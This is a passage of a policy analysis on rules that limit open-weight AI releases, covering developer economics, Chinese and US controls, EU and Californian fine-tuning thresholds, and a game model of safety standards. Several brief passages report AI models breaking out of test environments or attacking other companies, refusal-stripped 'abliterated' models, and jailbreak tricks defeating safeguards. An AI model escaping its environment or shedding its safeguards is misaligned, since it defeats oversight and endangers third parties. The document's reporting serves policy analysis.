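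A limit can also be a test that delays publication. If the developer in the first example may sell API access during the test, it earns 0.045 a year while it waits, compared with 0.19 a year for a fully open model. If the model stays useful for a year, the developer will wait for a test that takes less than about seven and a half months. If a successor makes the model obsolete after four months, the developer will wait no more than two and a half months. A three-month test would therefore delay the open release in the first case and prevent it in the second.

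David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has made a similar complaint about Amodei's testing proposal. According to Fortune (2026), he called it "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval. He also argued that China would not adopt the same constraints. How long models waited would depend on how many testers the government hired and whether it tested only the few strongest models.

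### Staying just under a line

Economists who study taxes look for bunching, a cluster of people who report an income just below the point where a higher rate begins. The same method would show whether AI developers keep their training compute just below a limit, but it needs accurate figures, and few developers publish them. Outside estimates are too rough to tell a model at 90% of a limit from one at 110%.

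The few available figures suggest that the limits in force have not held Chinese developers back. Their largest training runs used about twice the 10^25 FLOP at which the European duties begin. The developers may have doubted that Europe would enforce those duties. Their runs remain far below 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the Californian law and the Chinese draft, but a shortage of chips is enough to explain that.

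The size limit in the Chinese draft will be easier to study, because anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters. ChinaTalk expects the next models from DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai to pass 2 trillion parameters, since all four already have models near or above 1 trillion. If several of them release flagship models with 1.9 trillion parameters in 2027, that would be good evidence that developers are avoiding the limit. Developers that plan to publish their weights have little reason to do so, because they would get an automatic licence under the draft. Those that sell private copies to foreign customers have much more reason to stay under the limit.

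### What Chinese laboratories did after the October draft

The draft of 16 October comes closest to a test of how developers respond to a release limit, because it proposed licences for the strongest Chinese models and surprised the industry. The table shows what developers did with the models most relevant to the draft.

| Model | What the developer did | Reason to doubt that the draft was the cause |
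|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters) | Moonshot published the weights on 27 July | The release came more than two months earlier |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai published the weights in August or October | Z.ai had no model above 2 trillion parameters |
| Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | Tencent and Moonshot reduced offensive cyber abilities | The government was also pressing for safer models in other ways |
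| Newest Qwen flagship | Alibaba launched it without weights | Alibaba has launched flagships without weights before |
| GLM-5.5 | Z.ai missed the expected November release | New American limits on computing power |

Kimi K3's weights are public even though the model is well over the size limit. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) dates the release to 27 July, so Moonshot published the weights under the old rules. The draft would not require a licence for technology that is already public, which gives a developer with a large unreleased model a reason to publish it before the final catalogue appears.

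Sources disagree about when GLM-5.3's weights were released, so it may not be an example of such a rush. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported on 22 October, six days after the draft, that the weights were becoming public. Ding and Anderson put the open release in August. If they are right, it cannot have been a response to the draft. They also say that Z.ai reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before the release.

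The changes to cyber abilities fit the draft best. According to Ding and Anderson, recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot are worse at attacking computer systems and better at defending them. According to Akin, the draft would ban the export of some AI technology for writing malicious code and require a licence to export some technology that finds security flaws. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of Hy4 before releasing it in November, within about a month of the draft. Moonshot made similar changes to Kimi K3.1 Pro and still published the weights.

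But the draft was only one of several pressures. In October, the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. In early November, China's economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said publicly that models would soon be able to do real harm, so the company may have acted on its own judgement. It may also have started the work well before 16 October.

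In this response, the developer removes one ability and publishes the rest, an option that neither Qiu and colleagues' game nor the calculations above include. It may harm specialists least, since a hospital or a law firm loses nothing when a model gets worse at breaking into networks, though a company that tests its clients' defences loses more. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving offensive cybersecurity material out of training strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but that no method removes the risk completely.

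Alibaba's decision is harder to link to the draft. The automatic licence would have let it publish the weights almost as soon as it filed, so the draft made release only slightly harder. Keeping a strong model closed also protects Alibaba's API income, and both Alibaba and Meta had kept strong models closed before any limit existed.

US limits on access to computing power are a strong alternative explanation for delayed releases. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) describes an American rule, in effect since 19 November, on foreign data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. Some operators need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Reuters' sources said that GLM-5.5 was behind schedule, and one expected the rule to push it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that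 the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all access to overseas computing.

American laboratories have also made it harder to copy their models through distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects this to slow updates to existing Chinese models first, and the limits on computing to mostly affect the next flagship models. If Chinese open releases fall in 2027, researchers would have to separate the effect of the Chinese draft from the effects of both American measures before attributing the fall to the draft. Nobody appears to have separated these effects yet.

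### Withdrawing from a market

Meta has refused to license some of its models in the European Union. Its September 2024 licence for Llama 3.2 gives people who live in the EU and companies based there no rights to the multimodal versions, which handle images as well as text. The text-only versions stayed available there. Llama 4 has the same exclusion. Meta blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. Its main difficulty at the time was data protection law, which affected its plans to train on Europeans' posts. Meta was also campaigning for clearer European rules, so the exclusion may have been partly a bargaining tactic. The case suggests that a developer will withhold models from a region because of legal risk, but it doesn't show that a compute or capability limit would have the same effect.

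One withdrawal of closed models had a much clearer cause. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes the American order of 12 June that led Anthropic to cut off every user of Claude Fable 5. The order required a licence for any foreign user, inside or outside the United States, and also covered Claude Mythos 5. There is little doubt that it caused the withdrawal, because no company would cut off its paying customers overnight for commercial reasons.

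For open weights, a licence requirement for foreign users like this one would amount to a ban on publication, because a company that publishes weights cannot control who copies them. Anthropic could at least restore access once the government allowed it, and it might in time have built a way to check users' nationality.

R Street Institute's *Model Panic* says the shutdown lasted 18 days and argues that it helped Chinese developers of cheaper open-weight models. It also argues that the shutdown revealed that the American government had a kill switch, which would make foreign customers wary of American AI. Both effects are plausible. But Chinese models were already gaining users quickly, so measuring the shutdown's effect would require comparing their use during those 18 days with the trend before and after.

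### Why harm to outsiders may justify a limit

A developer and a specialist can negotiate almost everything they exchange, but people harmed by a misused model have no say. Lawsuits may not compensate them either, because a court may never trace the attacker's copy to a company that could pay. Since nobody can recall published weights, the risk of uncompensated harm is the main argument for a check before publication.

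Safeguards built into an open model offer limited protection. According to an article in Lawfare, research released in May 2026 showed that people can remove them quickly and easily. The article compares this with the July break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI had switched off its models' safeguards to measure their full ability. It argues that if developers keep publishing stronger models, someone will deliberately remove the safeguards from those models too.

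The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 US government test in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common tricks, compared with 8% for American reference models. The gap partly reflects how carefully companies train their models, and it understates the problem for open weights in general because a determined user can retrain even a carefully trained model. British government testers also found that Kimi K3 broke out of its test environment, though it did not attack other companies as OpenAI's models had.

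An article in Tech Policy Press accepts that banning open models as such would be a terrible idea and that open weights help specialists. But it argues that the ordinary use of any AI model carries foreseeable risks, and that all developers, including developers of open models, should have to reduce those risks to an acceptable level.

Critics question how much of the protection developers must provide. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* lists others who can prevent harm: firms that deploy models and filter requests, banks that block suspicious payments, and suppliers that control the ingredients of weapons. Suppliers seem better placed to prevent biological or chemical attacks, which need physical materials, than cyberattacks, which need little more than a computer. The article also argues that rules built around a developer's safeguards fall hardest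 on open models. They do, but if those safeguards are less effective once the weights are public, the heavier burden reflects a greater risk.

### When foreign models fill the gap

A limit in one country does not bind developers elsewhere. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would shift users of open models towards Chinese ones, because most governments, universities and startups cannot afford to build their own. Brookings adds that rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems at home and give up leadership in open models abroad.

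The calculations above suggest that a specialist might switch to a weaker foreign model if it were fully open. In the field where adaptation matters most, the specialist earns 0.17 with partial access to a domestic model and would earn 0.27 with a fully open foreign model half as good. In the field with a strong base model, the foreign model would have to be about two-thirds as good to be worth switching to. These comparisons assume that the specialist has no security or political worries about the foreign model, which is often untrue, as Cursor's review of its Chinese base models showed.

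Chinese models were already the leading alternative before any American limit. The Manhattan Institute reports that they made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, against 36.5% for American models. Chinese developers also use looser licences. Among models with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese releases had an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29% of American ones. Specialists could therefore switch to Chinese models, but these figures do not measure how many would do so because of a rule, since the Chinese share grew while American developers were free to release any model.

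An American limit would also prevent less misuse than it seems to, because the strongest open models are Chinese. The Manhattan Institute reports that the UK AI Security Institute found the best of them four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. An American open model no more capable than these would add little to what attackers can already download. A limit would matter more if an American company were about to publish a much more capable one.

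A limit can also hurt defenders, some of whom turn to open models when closed ones refuse to help, as Hugging Face's team did in July. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* says other security researchers had complained about the same kind of refusals from Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Under a limit on new releases, defenders would keep the open models they already have, but these would fall further behind the newer models available to some attackers. Giving approved security teams access to less restricted closed models would reduce this loss, although a small company under attack might not get approval in time.

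All of these burdens are harder to justify when a limit measures ability poorly. A compute limit of 10^26 FLOP would not have covered any Chinese model released by October 2026, including Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. Distillation makes compute a worse measure of ability, because a developer can get much of a stronger model's skill without repeating its training. A size limit of 2 trillion parameters would cover Kimi K3 but not any DeepSeek model so far, including the one that hackers used in 14 countries. Testing a model for dangerous abilities would be a better guide, but it is slower and more expensive than counting compute or parameters.

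### The July letter

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter defending open weights on 24 July 2026, with 25 signatories. By 2 August it had 235, including OpenAI (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Less than two weeks earlier, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 2026) had described the two companies as jointly opposing open models.

The signatories compare open weights with the open-source software of the 1980s, which now runs much of the internet. They argue that open models let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced AI without paying frontier prices for every task, and that competition among models spreads the gains. On control, they argue that customers who invest in a model want to be sure of keeping the knowledge they have built up with it, which is close to Xu and colleagues' idea of lock-in.

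Nvidia and the other signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, and that outside researchers can find faults in an open model and help fix them. They also argue that closed models can fail or leak in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They ask the government for restraint in regulating open models, computing power for startups and researchers, and shared datasets and testing tools. They also want the law to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying of closed models.

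Many of the signatories sell hardware, cloud services or products that gain from free models. Closed laboratories have an interest too. Axios reports that critics, including Sacks, say closer scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, with safety rules protecting the largest companies from competitors. Both sides' motives are a reason to check their arguments, but they are not evidence of how dangerous a model is.

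### Amodei's reply

In a reply that Anthropic published on 27 July, Dario Amodei denies that the company wanted a ban. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good that costs nothing beyond the computing needed to run it. He sets out two fears and explains why a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models would address neither.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He argues that this danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes its models, and that the most dangerous one might be a secret model for the army. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, and that the models' own goals will go wrong. He thinks open weights may make these risks worse, because guardrails and monitoring are difficult to apply.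 But legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers, so stopping them from using Chinese models would mostly protect American AI companies from competition.

Amodei instead proposes tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models before release. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks and would exempt weaker models, such as those from startups and universities. Testing would have to be global to be effective, and he thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons out of self-interest.

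He agrees with the letter that open weights expand access, give customers control, and strengthen competition in at least some uses. He disagrees with its claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute.

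Each side cites the example that supports its position. Access to a strong open model helped the Hugging Face team in time because the team could analyse an attack within hours, but no model can shorten a vaccination campaign to a few hours. The right policy for cyberattacks may therefore be wrong for biology, and a limit based on general ability or compute does not distinguish between the two.

The remaining disagreement is over the burden of proof. The signatories accept evaluation and deliberate attacks on models by testers, and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wants the developer of a strong model to pass a test before any harm has occurred. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable if people can repair the damage and restrict the next model, but it is a poor policy if the harm could be an epidemic. The weakness of testing first is that someone has to decide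 what result counts as a failure. Amodei does not set that level in his reply or say what should happen to an open model that fails.

### Trading legal protection for open releases

The American laboratories that keep their models closed have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour so that they can cooperate against threats such as the theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute would grant that protection only to laboratories that regularly release open models that have passed an outside risk evaluation.

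This offer rewards openness but also limits it. In the game, a laboratory would accept if legal protection were worth more than the income it lost by publishing. Because laboratories choose whether to accept, the regulator doesn't need to estimate that loss, as it would to set a penalty. However, a laboratory with a very profitable closed model may decline, and its models are the ones specialists would most like to have.

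A release schedule would itself be useful to specialist firms, because a firm that knows when the next base model will arrive can decide whether to train on the current one or spend its money on data and tests that it can reuse.

The published models would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to release, and of little use to rivals who want to copy the developers' best work. The Institute believes that such models exist but admits that the range may be narrow. If evaluators ask how much danger a release adds to what people can already download, an American model slightly better than the best Chinese one could pass, and stronger American releases would be allowed as Chinese models improve. If evaluators instead ask whether a model could help an attacker at all, probably no competitive model would pass, and improvements in Chinese models would not change that.

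### Controls on computing and services

Khawam looks for ways to reduce the risk without stopping publication. According to a summary in Dog Shirt Daily's *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle*, he concludes that export controls can work at chokepoints such as the supply of computing power and services that help users customise models, but that controls on the weights themselves run into legal and practical obstacles. He expects open models to remain widely available whatever the United States does.

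Amodei's first proposal, tighter control of chips, and the November rule on overseas data centres are both chokepoint measures. They do not require anyone to judge whether a particular model is dangerous. They make strong models slower and more expensive to train, so they affect even companies that would never submit to an American test. Their effect will vary between companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips, while other Chinese developers combine Nvidia and domestic hardware. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on its processors.

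A chip control can affect specialists much as a release limit does. If it means Moonshot's flagships arrive once a year instead of twice, firms that build on them get fewer and later base models, even if Moonshot publishes every one. American specialists would also be hurt, since no American open model yet matches the Chinese ones on both price and quality.

Beijing could also restrict the supply of Chinese open models. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets the October draft as a signal that China could stop the flow of open models but isn't doing so now. That possibility may affect firms that adapt these models before any model becomes unavailable. A firm that doubts it will have access to the next Kimi or Qwen has less reason to spend money on training that works only with the current one, and more reason to keep its data and tests ready for another developer's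 model.

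## When legal duties fall on the specialist

The release rules described so far apply to developers. But a specialist that does enough further training on an open model can legally become the developer of the resulting model, and it may have legal duties for the product it sells even if it does no training.

### The European one-third test

The AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", the company that develops a model and places it on the European market under its own name. The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the company becomes one only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses compute as a practical sign of such a change,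 so a specialist normally becomes the provider of the modified model if its training took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The test covers only outside firms. Later training by the original developer counts as part of the same model, as Orrick explains.

A specialist whose changes exceed the threshold takes on a provider's ordinary duties, but only for those changes. It has to document the modification, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. If it is based outside the EU, it also needs a representative there.

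The duties are much heavier if the original model poses systemic risk. The modified model then counts as posing systemic risk too, and the specialist owes all the testing, reporting and security duties described earlier. A specialist that modifies such a model using 34% as much compute as its original training took owes all of these duties, while one that uses 32% normally owes nothing.

### How far most specialists are below the line

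Suppose a developer used 10^25 FLOP to train a base model with 100 billion active parameters. By the rule of thumb used earlier, training takes 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so the developer trained it on about 17 trillion tokens. The specialist's threshold is a third of the developer's compute, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Specialist's training | Tokens | FLOP | Share of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 documents of 2,000 tokens, used three times | 300 million | 1.8 × 10^20 | 0.005% |
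| Continued training on a large specialist library | 30 billion | 1.8 × 10^22 | 0.5% |
| Enough to reach the line | 5.6 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 100% |

The ordinary fine-tuning run in the first row would have to be about 18,500 times larger to reach the threshold. Each token takes the specialist as much compute as it took the developer, so to meet the test the specialist must train on roughly a third as much material as the developer did. Few firms have that much. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the test for now and calls it primarily forward-looking.

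Cursor is an exception. By its vice president's estimate, reported in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), it used about three times as much compute on Composer 2 as Moonshot used on the base model, or about nine times the European threshold. Cursor would probably count as the provider of Composer 2 in Europe, and it couldn't claim the open-source exemption because it keeps the weights private.

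A specialist also has to know how much compute went into the base model, but many developers don't publish the figure. If the specialist can't reasonably know or estimate it, the Commission replaces the line with a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for all others. For example, if a developer used 5 × 10^24 FLOP and kept that secret, the specialist's line would fall from 1.7 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 50 times lower. The developer's secrecy makes the specialist more likely to owe duties, although the ordinary run in the table would still be far below this lower line.

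Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's risks. The law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge points out that small fine-tuning runs on open-weight models have materially changed what the models can do. Removing a model's refusals also takes very little compute, so the people who publish these "abliterated" models fall far below the one-third threshold. That threshold is only indicative, and the Commission could still decide that a small modification caused a significant change, but a specialist has no way to predict when it would.

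### Duties that don't depend on training

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes the duties attached to a model from those for a system, the finished product built around it. A company that sells an AI system for a use that is high-risk under the Act, such as recruitment, must meet the Act's requirements for that system even if the company has not changed the open model it uses. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system also becomes its provider.

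These rules will affect far more specialists than the one-third test. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk activities and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The Act already bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, a prohibition that took effect on 2 December 2026.

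A specialist can also inherit the duties for a whole model it didn't train. If a developer clearly excludes the European market, and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, the Commission treats the second company as the model's provider. Meta's licences for its multimodal Llama models may not have this effect, because they exclude licensees based in the EU rather than products sold there.

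### Fine-tuning in the Californian laws

SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have made a specialist the developer of a new covered model if it fine-tuned an existing one with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a cost of more than $10 million (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). Below that line, the original developer would have stayed responsible, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Guide to SB 1047*. In what looks like a drafting mistake, the bill's definition of a fine-tuned derivative, read literally, included only copies that cost more than $10 million to tune, which would leave out nearly every real one.

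The allocation would have been awkward for open weights because a developer that published them would have had duties covering derivatives made by people it did not know. Before release, the developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause mass casualties or comparable harm, and its tests would have had to address later modifications.

SB 53, the law California passed instead, has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. Under the definitions reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a model's compute total includes the developer's own later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but a company is a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 FLOP on the model.

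Suppose a developer trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and a specialist adds 2 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds the threshold, but neither company used enough on its own to be a frontier developer, so apparently nobody has to file a report. California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether to update these definitions.

The next table compares the lines for two base models, assuming that the larger one also meets SB 1047's cost conditions.

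| Rule | What makes the specialist responsible | Base of 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Base of 2 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | More than a third of the original compute | 6.7 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^25 |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A fixed amount of fine-tuning on a covered model | No fine-tuning line, because the base isn't covered | 3 × 10^25 |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP of its own | 10^26 | 10^26 |

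### A game about safety standards

These laws assign duties to one company or the other without much evidence about how the second company will react. Laufer and colleagues study that reaction in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, which adds safety and a regulator to their fine-tuning game:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist, both or neither.
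2. The two firms agree on δ, the developer's share of revenue.
3. The developer builds a model with performance α0 and safety β0.
4. The specialist raises these to α1 and β1, and the firms divide the revenue.

If either firm withdraws, neither earns anything. In the simplest version, the firms choose only safety. The developer builds safety to β0 at a cost of β0², and the specialist raises it to β1 at a cost of (β1 − β0)². Revenue equals β1. With no rule and an equal revenue split, the developer builds 0.25, the specialist adds 0.25, and each makes a profit of 3/16, as in the basic game.

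Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, slightly less than the 0.5 it reaches without the rule. Final safety falls to 0.49, because the developer now knows that the specialist must reach that level or leave the market. If the developer does no safety work, the specialist's best choice is to do all of it, since the cost of 0.240 is less than its half of the revenue, 0.245. The developer saves the whole cost of its own safety work and loses only half of 0.01 in revenue.

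The table gives this case and two that Laufer and colleagues work through, in which the firms choose δ to maximise their total profit. The cases with a fixed δ and a rule on the specialist alone are new calculations from the same formulas.

| Minimum safety | δ | Developer's safety | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
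| 0.49 for the specialist | Fixed at 0.5 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | Renegotiated to 0.88 | 0.245 | 0.49 | 0.370 | 0 |
| 1 for the specialist | Fixed at 0.5 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With δ fixed at 0.5, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 leads the developer to stop its safety work, and final safety falls to the minimum. A minimum of 0.49 lowers safety only slightly, from 0.50, but weaker minimums in this range lower it more, by up to a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer would lose too much revenue by stopping, so it ignores the rule. A minimum above 0.5 raises safety, but the developer leaves the specialist with just enough to stay in business.

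Laufer and colleagues prove that, however the two firms share revenue, some weak standard on the specialist alone lowers safety. In simulations that also include performance, the developer often responds to a rule on the specialist by working only on performance.

### Why standards on both firms can help both

In the last row of the table, safety and total profit match what a single owner of both stages would choose. The firms can't reach this outcome without a rule, because the specialist moves last. Suppose they agreed that the developer would build 0.5 and the specialist would add another 0.5. Once the developer had built its half, the specialist would earn more by adding only 0.25, making a profit of 0.31 instead of the 0.25 it would make by keeping the agreement. The developer would be left with a profit of 0.125, less than it earns without any agreement, so it would not build 0.5.

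Setting a minimum for each firm makes the promise credible, much as the penalty does in Qiu and colleagues' weak-model example. The developer can no longer leave the work to the specialist, and the specialist can no longer stop early. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies openly ask for regulation.

### What the result depends on

The backfiring result holds only if customers will pay for safety. If they won't, the firms provide none unless a rule requires it, so any standard that the specialist can afford to meet raises safety. Customers will pay for a medical tool that makes fewer dangerous mistakes, but they have little reason to pay for a model that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon. The result is therefore probably a worse guide to rules against misuse than to rules about product quality.

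The game also assumes that a specialist can only add safety. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes how specialists can weaken a developer's safeguards, on purpose or by accident, or legitimately make a model more capable in ways that also help attackers. If fine-tuning destroys part of the developer's safety work, a standard on the developer achieves less than it does in the game, and a standard on the specialist matters more.

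In the model, each firm knows the other's costs and always obeys the rule or leaves. Costs are quadratic, though Laufer and colleagues expect similar results for steeper cost curves. A developer that serves many fields would also lose revenue in the unregulated ones if it cut its safety work, so it has less reason to do so when a rule covers only a few uses. Nobody appears to have tested the prediction on real companies.

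The developer's revenue share, δ, matters most for open weights. If the weights are free and bring in no related income, δ is zero, so the developer had no revenue reason to do safety work before the rule, and a weak standard on specialists can't make it do less. If an open developer earns the equivalent of a 10% share, perhaps through hosting, only a minimum between 0.475 and 0.5 backfires. But the standards that help both firms at an equal split would make this developer lose money, since building safety to 0.5 costs 0.25 and brings in 0.1. A closed developer could bargain for a larger share to cover the cost, but a developer of free weights has nobody to bargain with, so it would withdraw the model or start charging for it.

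The European rules resemble the arrangement that backfires. For models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, the Act requires developers to provide documentation but not to meet a particular level of safety, while specialists in high-risk fields will have to meet safety requirements. Whether safety suffers depends on how strict those requirements turn out to be compared with what careful firms already do.

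### Responsibility without a contract

A firm that buys access to a closed model can ask the developer for test results, help after an incident or compensation if the model causes harm. A firm that downloads free weights usually has only a licence, so it can't pass a regulator's questions back to the developer. Moonshot's partnership with Cursor shows that a contract is possible, but most specialists are too small to interest the developer in one.

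European rules require developers of closed models to give documentation to firms that build on them, but exempt some open developers. A specialist adapting an exempt model has to work from the weights and whatever information the developer publishes with them. The specialist can complain to the Commission about a developer that breaks its duties, but not about the lack of documents the developer didn't have to write.

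Who counts as the modifier can also depend on who controls the weights. The Commission considers this an important factor when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API. The developer keeps the weights in that case, so it may remain the responsible party. When a specialist downloads the weights and changes them, the specialist is clearly the modifier.

Williams and colleagues find that the specialist may know too little about the base model to test its own changes properly, and that the developer can't foresee every modification. They consider three remedies: duties on specialists, duties on developers to limit risky modifications, and clearer liability law or voluntary guidance. They favour guidance now, some requirements on developers, and targeted duties on specialists only if specialists can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Requiring developers to limit risky modifications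 suits closed models, since a developer can refuse a dangerous fine-tuning request sent to its API. With open weights, the developer has to act before release, by leaving dangerous material out of the training data or by not publishing the weights.

### What compliance costs a small specialist

Nobody seems to have published figures on what these duties cost a small specialist. Williams and colleagues warn that regulation can burden smaller companies disproportionately, but give no figures. The Future Society's estimate covered developers of very large models. The survey by Mozilla and SlashData grouped compliance together with security and privacy, and did not cover the cost of compliance.

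The burden is likely to be heavier for smaller firms because much of the work doesn't shrink with the company. Suppose documents and tests for a high-risk product cost $150,000, whoever sells it. A firm that expects the product to earn $2 million before that expense would barely notice, but one that expects $100,000 would drop the product or sell it for a use the rules don't cover.
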